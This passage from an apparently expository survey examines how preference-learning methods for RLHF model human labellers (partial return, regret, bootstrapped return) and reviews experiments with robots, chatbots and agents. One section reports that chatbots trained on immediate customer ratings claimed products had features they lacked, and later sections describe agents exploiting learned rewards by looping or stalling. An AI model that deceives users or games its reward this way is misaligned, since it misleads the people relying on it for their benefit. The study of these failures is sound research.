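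Early learners based on regret, like the one in the delivery game, needed too much computation for complicated robots. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to skip the rewards. They assume that the ideal agent maximises reward but also values some randomness in its actions. For such an agent, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability of taking it:

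$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the agent values randomness. Since the regret rule scores a clip by adding up advantages, the learner can replace each one with a log probability:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The learner then searches for the policy that makes people's choices most probable. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and a policy gives probability 0.9 to each of the two actions in one clip and 0.1 to each of the two in another. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.81 and 0.01, so the predicted chance of choosing the first clip is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If people choose the second clip instead, the learner makes that clip's actions more likely. It learns the policy by fitting people's choices, with no trial and error afterwards.

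Hejna and colleagues got their main results on six simulated robot-arm tasks. When the learner received the robot's state as numbers and few comparisons per clip, their method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. When the learner received images, their method took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 for a method that first learns a reward on the assumption of partial return. But a program labelled all the comparisons by computing regret, so the results show that the method works if people judge by regret, not whether people do so.

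For a test with human labels, Hejna and colleagues reused four sets of comparisons from Kim and colleagues. They report these scores:

| Task and data | Partial return | Preference Transformer | Assumed regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
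| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

The regret-based method clearly wins on one set and loses on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the choices in the losing set don't follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but the written rules for the hopping robot and the walking robot were almost the same, so if planned rules make the poor result uninformative about ordinary judgements, they make the good result uninformative too.

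The methods compared also differ in more than the assumed rule. Because they had only 100 or 500 human choices per set, Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict people's choices between whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs for their own method. Scores for the same method also vary a good deal between papers. Preference Transformer scores 86.7 on the third set in this comparison but 69.0 in Kim and colleagues' own runs, a gap nearly as large as the regret-based method's lead.

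### What a better score can show

One learner can outperform another because its rule describes people better or because what it learns is easier to act on. In the robot-arm experiments, the labels followed regret, yet a learner that wrongly assumed partial return did about as well as the regret-based one on most tasks when both worked from images with few comparisons per clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why such a learner can succeed. The learner ends up with estimates of the advantage, and under some conditions these also work as rewards.

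Training both learners on computed labels as well as human ones, as Kim and colleagues did, helps separate the explanations. If a rule's lead is much larger with human labels than with labels from a rival rule, its fit to people probably explains the difference. The test needs many training runs per task, because the erratic hopping scores would otherwise hide a modest effect. It also needs labellers who haven't agreed on a scoring rule beforehand.

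In the delivery game, the researchers knew the rewards, so they could compare the two rules without agents by checking which better predicted choices the learner hadn't seen. In these robot tasks, they don't know what rewards the labeller has in mind. Knox and colleagues point out that partial return and regret then have the same form, a sum of one number per step. A flexible learner can fit the choices equally well whether those numbers stand for rewards or advantages, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show which rule people had used.

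Changing the task after people have given their feedback can help show whether that feedback carries information about the goal or only about the route. Suppose an agent has learned that every step towards a doorway is good, and someone then bricks up the doorway. The agent will walk into the bricks if the feedback covers only the route, but it can plan a way round if the feedback identifies the goal. Knox and Stone ran tests of this kind with the feedback from their endless maze. They found evidence that feedback given to far-sighted agents carried more information about where the water was, and that feedback given to short-sighted agents was more tied to the steps for getting there.

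## Comparing chatbot answers

In the most common use of RLHF, a labeller reads a prompt and two chatbot answers and picks the better one. The value of an answer often depends on what happens when the reader acts on it, so labellers have good reason to consider those consequences. But the standard method of learning from their choices works the same whether they do or not.

### One answer as one step

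Developers usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. They fit a score $g(x, y)$ for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ that best explains the labels under the logistic choice rule, then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Under partial return, $g$ is the reward for the answer. Under regret, it is the advantage $Q^*(x, y) - V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues point out that the procedure is the same in both cases and only the meaning of the score changes. The procedure is also the same under the other rules, because each gives an answer a single score.

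Suppose a user says their laptop won't start. Answer A guesses the most likely fault, which is worth 3 points and ends the conversation. Answer B asks what is on the screen, which is worth nothing yet but leads to a second answer worth 5. Labellers who count only the answer in front of them would choose A with probability 0.95, and labellers who look ahead would choose B with probability 0.88. The learner gives the higher score to whichever answer people tend to choose, so if labellers look ahead, the chatbot can learn to do the same even if the developer assumes they don't.

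### When the conversation continues

This kind of chatbot training is based only on the current answer, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has justified this for conversations with many turns, where rewards should add up. Comparing single answers can't settle the right discount factor, because under partial return the learner infers the same rewards for any discount factor. The regret reading avoids the problem because the best answer to any prompt has an advantage of 0, so a chatbot that always picks the best answer gains nothing by adding up later scores.

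This makes regret a tidier explanation of why the method works, but it isn't evidence of how labellers choose. Knox and colleagues ran the experiments in that paper on simulated choices in small grid worlds, and their human evidence for regret comes from the delivery game.

How a developer interprets the score matters once the chatbot has to plan a whole conversation. In the laptop example, scores of 2 for B and 0 for A fit the labels, but so do 0 and −2, because only the difference affects the choice. If the developer treats the first pair as rewards and adds them up, the chatbot may keep asking questions for 2 points each and never answer. If the developer treats the scores as advantages and sets the best response to each prompt at 0, asking more questions adds no points.

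### Advice before and after its consequences

A chatbot can also shape what the labeller expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise customers. For example, a customer needs an 8K television and has three televisions to choose from, but only the chatbot can see their features. The customer's actual benefit is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

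A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations to supply the training labels. In one version it judged the conversations straight after deciding what to buy, while in the other it first learned whether the product met the requirement. In simulated tests, one chatbot trained on immediate judgements earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to its customers was −0.71. Training the same chatbot on the later judgements instead raised the average benefit to 0.18. Liang and colleagues give examples of chatbots trained on immediate judgements claiming that products had features they lacked.

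They then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person used one of the chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated the chatbot before and after learning how the purchase had turned out. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
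|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The differences in the last three rows are large and statistically significant. But the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so everyone who asked the same question in a given scenario got the same reply. The results therefore depend more on the ten scenarios than one would expect from the number of participants.

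The training labels also came from a program, so the study doesn't directly show what human labels would have taught the chatbots. Liang and colleagues checked the program against people in another ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and it matched the majority's choice every time. That is encouraging, but a program that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

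The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 could mean that people hadn't thought about the consequences when they gave the first rating, or that they had thought about them and believed the chatbot. They clearly had expectations when they decided what to buy, since a person who needs 8K resolution and buys a television described as 8K expects to get it. It is less clear whether those expectations also affected their satisfaction.

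Early satisfaction correlated significantly with actual benefit for the chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome (p = 0.0005), but not for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). We would expect this if people rated the advice by the outcome they expected from it, because their forecasts would be accurate only when the chatbot was truthful. This is only weak evidence that they did. The two correlations may not differ, even though only one was significant, and people may simply have disliked hearing that no product was suitable.

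A better test would be to warn half the customers, just before the first rating, that the chatbot often gets product features wrong, while keeping the conversation and the purchase the same. The warning should lower the ratings of people who anticipate consequences but not of people who ignore them. The result would also affect the choice of remedy. Reminding labellers to think ahead might help if they had forgotten to, but it would do little for those who had thought ahead and believed a false claim.

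Showing the outcome works in either case, because it moves the future into the segment. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after $N$ steps of consequences is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 6.3 points after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. Advice whose effects take years to appear would need a very long simulation or a different method.

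The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence the errors. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own underlying model to predict the outcomes, the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

A labeller who sees what happened may still not know what else was possible. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned that it met the requirement, but not that they had overpaid. To judge the advice by regret, a labeller would have needed information about the other dishwasher. Labels given after the outcome can also be affected by outcome bias, for instance if a customer blames an honest chatbot for a gamble that failed.

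### Do people finish the answer in their heads?

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* claims that people judge unfinished reasoning by its likely ending. It supports this claim with drawings of hypothetical choices and older psychological research on imagined futures and alternatives, but reports no experiment in which people judge partial answers.

Its method, RePO, scores each step of an answer by the negative of

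$$V^{\pi^*}(x) - Q^{\mu}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next step and $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answer. The first term is the value of continuing in the best possible way, and the second is the value of taking this step and letting $\mu$ continue. The formula therefore assumes that a labeller imagines $\mu$ finishing the answer, much as Dandekar and colleagues assume that labellers imagine a particular agent.

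The training data don't test that assumption. For general questions, GPT-5-mini graded complete answers from four language models, and the highest-scoring answer was labeled as preferred. For mathematics, a correct solution was always preferred to an incorrect one. In the final tests, other language models judged the answers to general questions.

The results compare RePO with DPO, a standard method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, and with KTO, which draws on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the chatbot's answers, and the other two tests measure accuracy in mathematics. All figures are percentages:

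| Test | Model size (parameters) | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO throughout but performs about as well as KTO, which doesn't assume foresight. On the mathematics tests, the researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and a variant of it, and trained both with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. These differences may explain some of RePO's lead over DPO.

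One experiment comes closer to testing the claim about unfinished answers. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) from correct solutions and added pairs that labelled the complete version as better than the shortened one. This raised DPO's GSM8K score on the smaller model from 72.6 to 77.7 but hardly changed RePO's. The researchers take this as a sign that RePO already reflects people's dislike of incomplete reasoning. But DPO scored 77.3 without these pairs in the main results, and measured against that figure the gain is only 0.4 points. The researchers also labelled the complete solutions as better by rule, rather than asking people to choose. A labeller who never looks ahead would probably choose them too, because the shortened versions have no final answer.

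### Judging agents that take many steps

A chatbot that books flights or repairs software may take dozens of steps, so its work is more like the robot clips. Someone who judges it halfway through has to consider how the rest of the run might go, but many projects avoid this by showing people the finished run. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of automated judges for computer-using agents, three annotators independently labelled every run that passed an initial filter, and labelling and checking took about 800 hours. However, comparing complete runs from the same starting point can't separate partial return from regret unless chance affects what happens in them.

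Instructions often specify what annotators should judge. Annotators for *RideWay* (2026) compared two successful runs of the same task and said which had fewer avoidable detours. Annotators for *PADMÉ* (2026) judged a single named criterion and were told that a run could fail the task and still be the better one. The question about avoidable detours resembles regret, because a detour is avoidable only if a better route exists. *RideWay* also had people do the tasks and used their median number of steps as the standard of effort, which is a practical substitute for knowing the best possible behaviour.

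Other projects collect judgements of individual steps. The guidelines for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tell annotators to record what the agent attempted, advanced and completed at each step towards a subgoal. A step that advances a subgoal therefore gets credit for improving the agent's prospects, but annotators might judge differently without the guidelines.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people decided whether an agent should answer from information it already had or look it up again. Their choice depended on whether they thought the information was out of date, so their beliefs about the world directly affected the labels. Agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the researchers excluded the uncertain cases from their evaluation, which left 3,016 of 5,592 cases. The excluded cases are probably those where a slightly different forecast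 would have changed the answer.

People seem to agree less about an agent's decisions than about its results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 for whether the agent had achieved the goal and 0.45 for whether its process was acceptable. If this holds more widely, labels based on the quality of decisions will be noisier than labels based on outcomes. However, the gap may not be reliable, since annotators disagreed about the process on 28 runs and about the outcome on 21, a difference of only seven.

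None of these projects was designed to compare choice rules, but one existing design could help. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) had 17 people vote on finished research reports and separately approve or disapprove of the steps that produced them. Hiding the final report from half the annotators would show whether people approve of a step because it looks promising or because they know it turned out well.

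Researchers would need human labels for this. Language models supplied most of the preferences in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), for example, and two people checked only a sample.

### Is there a settled preference to find?

All of this assumes that labellers' choices reveal a preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer without having one. They searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for answers that the same person had rated more than once. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

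The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. These categories rely on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could hold a stable view of the content. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

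In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts the overall result in one direction instead of cancelling out.

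Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favour people who use the top of the scale. Filtering may therefore change the verdicts without making them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves the learned rewards.

These are also ratings, whereas labellers in RLHF usually compare two answers. Someone whose scores change from one day to the next may still prefer the same answer on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences in many cases where one answer is clearly better.

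Inconsistent labels can still be useful. Suppose 30% of labels are coin flips and the rest favour answer A 90% of the time. A then wins 78% of the time. The learner will estimate A's lead at 1.3 points instead of 2.2, but will still rank A first. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They worry about labels that reflect no preference at all, and about errors that follow a pattern, such as favouring a particular wording. More data would reduce the effect of coin flips but would not remove a bias towards certain wording.

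A labeller may change their answer because they predict different outcomes, even if their goals stay the same. For example, they may imagine a piece of medical advice working well one day and going wrong the next, while wanting the same thing for the patient both times. Repeating the comparison with the likely consequences written out would help to show whether their forecasts or their goals had changed. If the answers became more consistent, unstable forecasts were probably part of the problem.

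People may also choose by simple rules that involve little forecasting. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) models how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. The model simplifies each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", then combines the results into a score for each patient. The researchers fitted it separately to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another.

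One person cared mainly about whether a patient had any dependents and gave little extra credit for a second child. The expected gain in years of life affected this person's choices only when a patient had no dependents, so the person used the experimenters' forecast of this gain in some comparisons and ignored it in others. A single weight on future outcomes would not capture this pattern, although concern for a patient's dependents is also partly concern about the future.

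The new model predicted choices correctly 90% of the time in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic models that give each feature a fixed weight. This similar accuracy gives little reason to believe people used the more complicated rules, although the fitted rules are easier to interpret. Cousins and colleagues say researchers should run user studies to check whether people recognise and trust the rules.

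This research didn't cover chatbot answers, where labellers might use rules such as preferring an answer that cites a source. They could be using that rule in place of a forecast, because answers with sources have usually proved reliable, or they could simply like citations. Telling labellers that the chatbot often invents its sources would help to distinguish these explanations, since people who treat citations as a sign of reliable advice should then give citations less weight.

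## What a learner infers when it assumes the wrong rule

Mathematical results and simulations can show how much worse a learner does when it assumes the wrong choice model. Each one starts by specifying the rule the labeller follows, so they aren't evidence of how people choose. They are still useful because the evidence from people is consistent with several rules, and some wrong assumptions harm learning much more than others.

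A learner that assumes a slightly wrong rule for how people choose can infer a very wrong reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases in people's behaviour that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But they also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the learner's model of the person.

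In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that assuming the wrong kind of person harmed a learner's estimate of the person's rewards far more than the person's irrationality itself did. One simulated person sees only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is out of view. A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the larger one.

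### What unlimited choices can reveal

A choice model is identifiable if unlimited choices made under it are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the labeller's own. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so the segments at the top of the labeller's ranking contain all the best actions and no others. Any reward function that explains every choice must put the same segments at the top, so it must have the same best policies. The proof holds even if the labeller makes mistakes, as long as they choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time.

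Partial return is not identifiable in general. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning and of losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if a win pays 11 but not if it pays 9. A labeller who never makes a mistake compares the three possible segments:

| | A win pays 11 | A win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of the gamble | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
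| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tie, ahead of safe | Safe, ahead of win and loss, which tie |

Partial return gives the same ranking in both cases, so the learner can't work out whether to gamble, however many choices it sees. The change in expected return has the same weakness because it also counts luck.

Mistakes can supply the missing information, because under the logistic choice rule people make fewer of them when the gap between two segments is larger. The error rate therefore shows the size of the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones for this reason. With $\beta = 0.1$, a labeller picks the safe segment over the loss 73.1% of the time. They pick the win over the safe segment 75.0% of the time if its reward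 is 11 and 71.1% if its reward is 9. The learner should gamble if labellers pick the win over the safe segment more often than they pick the safe segment over the loss. Telling these shares apart with reasonable confidence takes about 4,000 comparisons of each pair. This method also requires the labeller's mistakes to follow the logistic curve exactly, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on that assumption.

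The problem can also arise when outcomes don't depend on chance. Knox and colleagues construct tasks roughly like this one. A robot can leave a room by a direct exit, which gives a reward of −3, or by two ordinary steps. Taking the two steps is better than the direct exit if each gives a reward of −1, but worse if each gives −2. A labeller who compares single steps without error prefers an ordinary step to the direct exit in both cases.

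### Turning a goal into something to avoid

Partial return has another problem, which remains even when choices are noisy. As in the delivery game, a learner can't tell from choices between segments of equal length whether the reward for a step is negative or positive. In the running example, adding 2 to the reward for every step fits those choices just as well, but a robot that maximizes the new reward does best by never arriving. Regret avoids this problem because adding 2 changes which actions are best, which changes the predicted choices.

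Adding pairs in which one van finishes early fixed the partial return learner's problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that adding these pairs made little difference to the regret learner, as one would expect. Knox and colleagues suspect that the partial return learner's problem is part of the reason many researchers make every episode last a fixed time.

The choice of pairs causes the problem as much as the rule does. Skalse and colleagues proved that logistic choices based on partial return determine the reward of every possible step, provided the labeller compares segments of all lengths and the learner knows the discount factor. For example, a labeller who compares one step with no step at all shows directly whether that step is worth taking for its own sake.

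### The Alignment Theorem

The proof for regret assumes that the labeller and the learner agree about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy wanted a guarantee for labellers with mistaken beliefs. Their Alignment Theorem starts from two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the labeller's preferences between whole futures. The second is that the labeller has beliefs about how the agent will act and how the world will respond after a segment ends. The labeller prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the future that starts with the first segment and continues according to those beliefs to the future that starts with the second and does the same.

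The labeller can be wrong about what happens after a segment ends, but must apply the same beliefs to every segment. The long-run share of time the labeller expects the robot to spend in each state also must not depend on where the segment ended. This excludes a labeller who thinks one segment leaves the robot permanently broken and the other doesn't.

If these axioms hold, then by the theorem some pair of a reward function and a value function explains all the labeller's choices by bootstrapped return, and in any such pair the reward function ranks whole futures as the labeller does. A learner that fits both functions can therefore keep the reward function and discard the value function, which contains the labeller's beliefs.

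To prove the first part, Marklund and Van Roy subtract the long-run average reward from each reward, which keeps the total over an endless future finite. That total equals the adjusted rewards inside the segment plus a value for its last state, a sum known as a bootstrapped return.

The second part needs only segments that end in the same state. Their final values cancel, so choices between them depend only on the rewards inside them. Suppose two reward functions both explain every choice, and each is rescaled so that its best step is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. If they still disagree about some step, say it is worth 0.7 under the first and 0.5 under the second. A long segment that repeats this step is then better under the first function, but worse under the second, than an equally long segment made up of 60% best steps and 40% worst steps. The two functions can't both explain the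 labeller's choice between these segments, so they must agree once rescaled. Rescaling doesn't affect which futures are better.

The proof requires the labeller to judge segments of unlimited length, including some that couldn't happen, such as a robot stepping forward from the same spot again and again without moving on. The theorem shows that bootstrapped return can separate goals from beliefs in principle, but not that a practical set of segments would be enough to do so.

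### When people and the learner use different rules

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes one rule and the labeller follows another. In the table, "Yes" means that the learned reward leads to behaviour the labeller wants, given unlimited choices to learn from. In the regret row, the learner knows how the world really works.

| Rule the labeller follows | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
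|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does well in the top row because it includes partial return as a special case, in which every state has a value of 0. If people don't look ahead, the learner can infer that from their choices.

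A learner that assumes labellers compare actions by regret can learn the wrong behaviour if they actually compare them by partial return. Suppose an agent in a good state loses 0.1 each step it stays and nothing by moving to a bad state, where it loses 1 on every step. It should stay. But a labeller who compares single steps by partial return will usually prefer the move, because that step loses nothing. The learner infers that moving is the better decision, and the agent ends up losing at least 0.5 per step on average instead of 0.1.

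In the bottom row, assuming partial return can make the learner rank the rewards of two actions in the wrong order. Suppose the first action earns nothing and leads to a state worth 1, while the second earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. Adding each action's reward to the value of the state it leads to gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so the labeller picks the first with probability 0.82. If the data contain enough such pairs, the learner will give the first action the higher reward. This can happen even when the labeller's values are correct, so improving people's forecasts would not remove the error.

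No learner in the table handles regret based on false beliefs. A labeller who thinks the grid wraps around sees a step into the left wall as an excellent decision, and all three learners end up rewarding that step. This limits the case for bootstrapped return, which separates goals from beliefs only if people weigh rewards and prospects as the rule assumes.

### Two labellers who disagree about the walls

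Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated labellers. For both, the goal is for a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there, with a reward of 1 for each step in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One labeller correctly assumes that the walls are solid. The other wrongly assumes that the robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, which would put every corner close to the goal. The two therefore give different answers about the same segments.

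The labellers compared short random segments by bootstrapped return, with logistic noise. The learner had to estimate a reward and a value for each cell. It recovered the same reward from both sets of choices, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.1 still matters, because only one of the 25 cells has any reward, so estimating zero everywhere would give an error of only 0.2.

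The delivery game had only 1,812 human comparisons, but its learner had to estimate just six numbers. Learning a separate reward and value for every state would require many human labels, even on a small map.

These figures come from pairs that end in different states. When Marklund and Van Roy made all segments end in the same state, the learner needed fewer comparisons. The advantage grew when they multiplied the labeller's values by 2, 4 or 8, which considerably slowed learning from ordinary pairs.

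The shape of the logistic curve explains this. If two evenly matched segments end in the same state, adding one point of reward to a segment raises the probability that the labeller chooses it from 0.50 to 0.73. If that segment instead ends in a state worth 8 points more, the extra point raises the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. The learner would need about 750 comparisons of the second kind to learn as much about a small difference in reward as it learns from one between evenly matched segments.

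Pairs with the same end state are harder to find outside a grid, since a robot rarely ends two recordings in exactly the same position. The cancellation also fails if the labeller learns something from the route. Someone who sees one robot stagger to a door and another walk there steadily may expect different things from them, even though both end up in the same place. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a related extension in which the labeller updates their beliefs about the world from what they see in a segment.

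### Advantages used as rewards

If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return mistakes advantages for rewards. In the running example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

Knox and colleagues proved in 2023 that this confusion is harmless if the advantages are exact. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. The highest total an agent can collect is therefore 0, and it gets this only by always taking a best action. Agents also learn faster from advantages than from the true reward, because each action's advantage immediately shows whether the action was a mistake.

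Learned advantages are only approximate, and the choices again leave a constant undetermined. Adding the same amount to every estimate changes what an agent does if it adds the estimates up:

| Amount added | Step towards the goal | Step away | One step away and one back | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes to the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Goes to the goal |
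| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Paces back and forth for ever |

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate goes to the goal in all three cases. Knox and colleagues predicted that the two kinds of agent would differ depending on whether any loop has a positive total. If one does, the agent that adds up the estimates never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, that agent always finishes, even in tasks where it would do better to continue.

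They tested the prediction in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, with labels computed from regret. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible. In the remaining 1,005 runs, assuming the wrong rule made no difference to performance, which may help explain why methods that assume partial return work as often as they do.

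Knox and colleagues also found that they could reduce the problem simply by letting segments run on after the task ends, with the agent staying in the finished state for a reward of 0. These extra steps give the estimates a fixed reference point and bring the best estimate in each state closer to 0, but they don't remove the bias entirely. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on partial return just because it often works.

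### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reports a much more worrying result. In its setup, people choose by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes they choose by partial return and assigns a reward to each state rather than each step. If people compare single moves from the same starting state, the learner learns the value of each state as its reward, so it treats states that are useful for reaching a goal as goals in themselves.

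Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, where it earns nothing. At each step it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. One more move takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

Suppose the chance is 1% and reaching the goal earns 100 points. An agent that keeps going round earns 0.97 points per step on average. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, going round earns 1.03 points per step on average and staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and, under the true reward, loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result.

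A slight mixture of reward and value can be enough to get the agent stuck. With these numbers, this happens once value makes up a little over 2% of the learned reward. If the chance is 1 in 15 and the goal's reward is 20, the threshold is about 13%. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the agent gets stuck if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is low enough. The danger is limited to tasks where the goal is hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

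Marklund and colleagues give a likely example from Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 experiments with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends it, whereas the agent can collect the learned reward for being on the ladder over and over. They accept that learned rewards in real tasks are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, so their theorem describes such cases only loosely.

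This result and the finding that advantages do little harm as rewards both concern people who look ahead and a learner that ignores this foresight. The results differ because an advantage compares the agent's prospects after a step with its prospects before it. An agent that stays on the top rung has not improved its prospects, so it gains nothing. If the learner instead rewards the value of the rung itself, the agent gains again at every step.

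People in the delivery game gave the first state only about half the weight that regret gives it, which puts them between the harmless case and the harmful one. Suppose a learner assumed partial return and was fitted to comparisons of single moves by people with exactly those weights. The learned reward would give a van about 15 points each time it drove into a wall and stayed in a cell worth $40, and the van could repeat this for ever. The weights are averages from three-move clips and may not apply to single moves, so this figure only illustrates the risk.

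The partial return learner in that experiment still drove well once it had suitable pairs. It could set rewards only for six features of the map, such as coins and brick, so it could not reward the van for being in a promising place. A neural network that takes the van's position as input could learn to give that reward.

### Wrong beliefs about a clumsy agent

Dandekar and colleagues studied what happens when labellers misjudge the agent instead of the world. Their standard is an ideal belief, which is the belief about the agent that would lead to the best policy it could learn from a given set of pairs. If a labeller's belief differs from the ideal by $\delta$ points in the value of one action, then

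$$J(\pi_{\delta}) \ge J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total discounted reward, $\pi_{\delta}$ is the policy trained on this labeller's choices, and $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ is the policy trained on the ideal choices. With an error of 2 points and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 20 points.

An error changes the policy only if it is large enough to make a worse action look best in some state. The agent then loses at most $\delta$ each time it takes that action, or at most $\delta/(1 - \gamma)$ in total if it does so at every step. If the agent spends only 5% of its discounted time in that state, the limit on the total loss falls from 20 points to 1.

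The proof assumes single-step segments, noiseless choices and a policy with a separate entry for every state. It also assumes that the ideal belief accurately describes what the trained agent will do. Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to noisy choices, but not to neural networks, where an error about one state can change behaviour in others.

For several errors, they use the same formula with the largest $\delta$, which can fail when two errors affect the same state. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and another is worth 7. A labeller who underrates the best action by 2 and overrates the other by 2 will prefer the worse one, which loses 3 points each time. The limit should therefore be twice as high in such cases.

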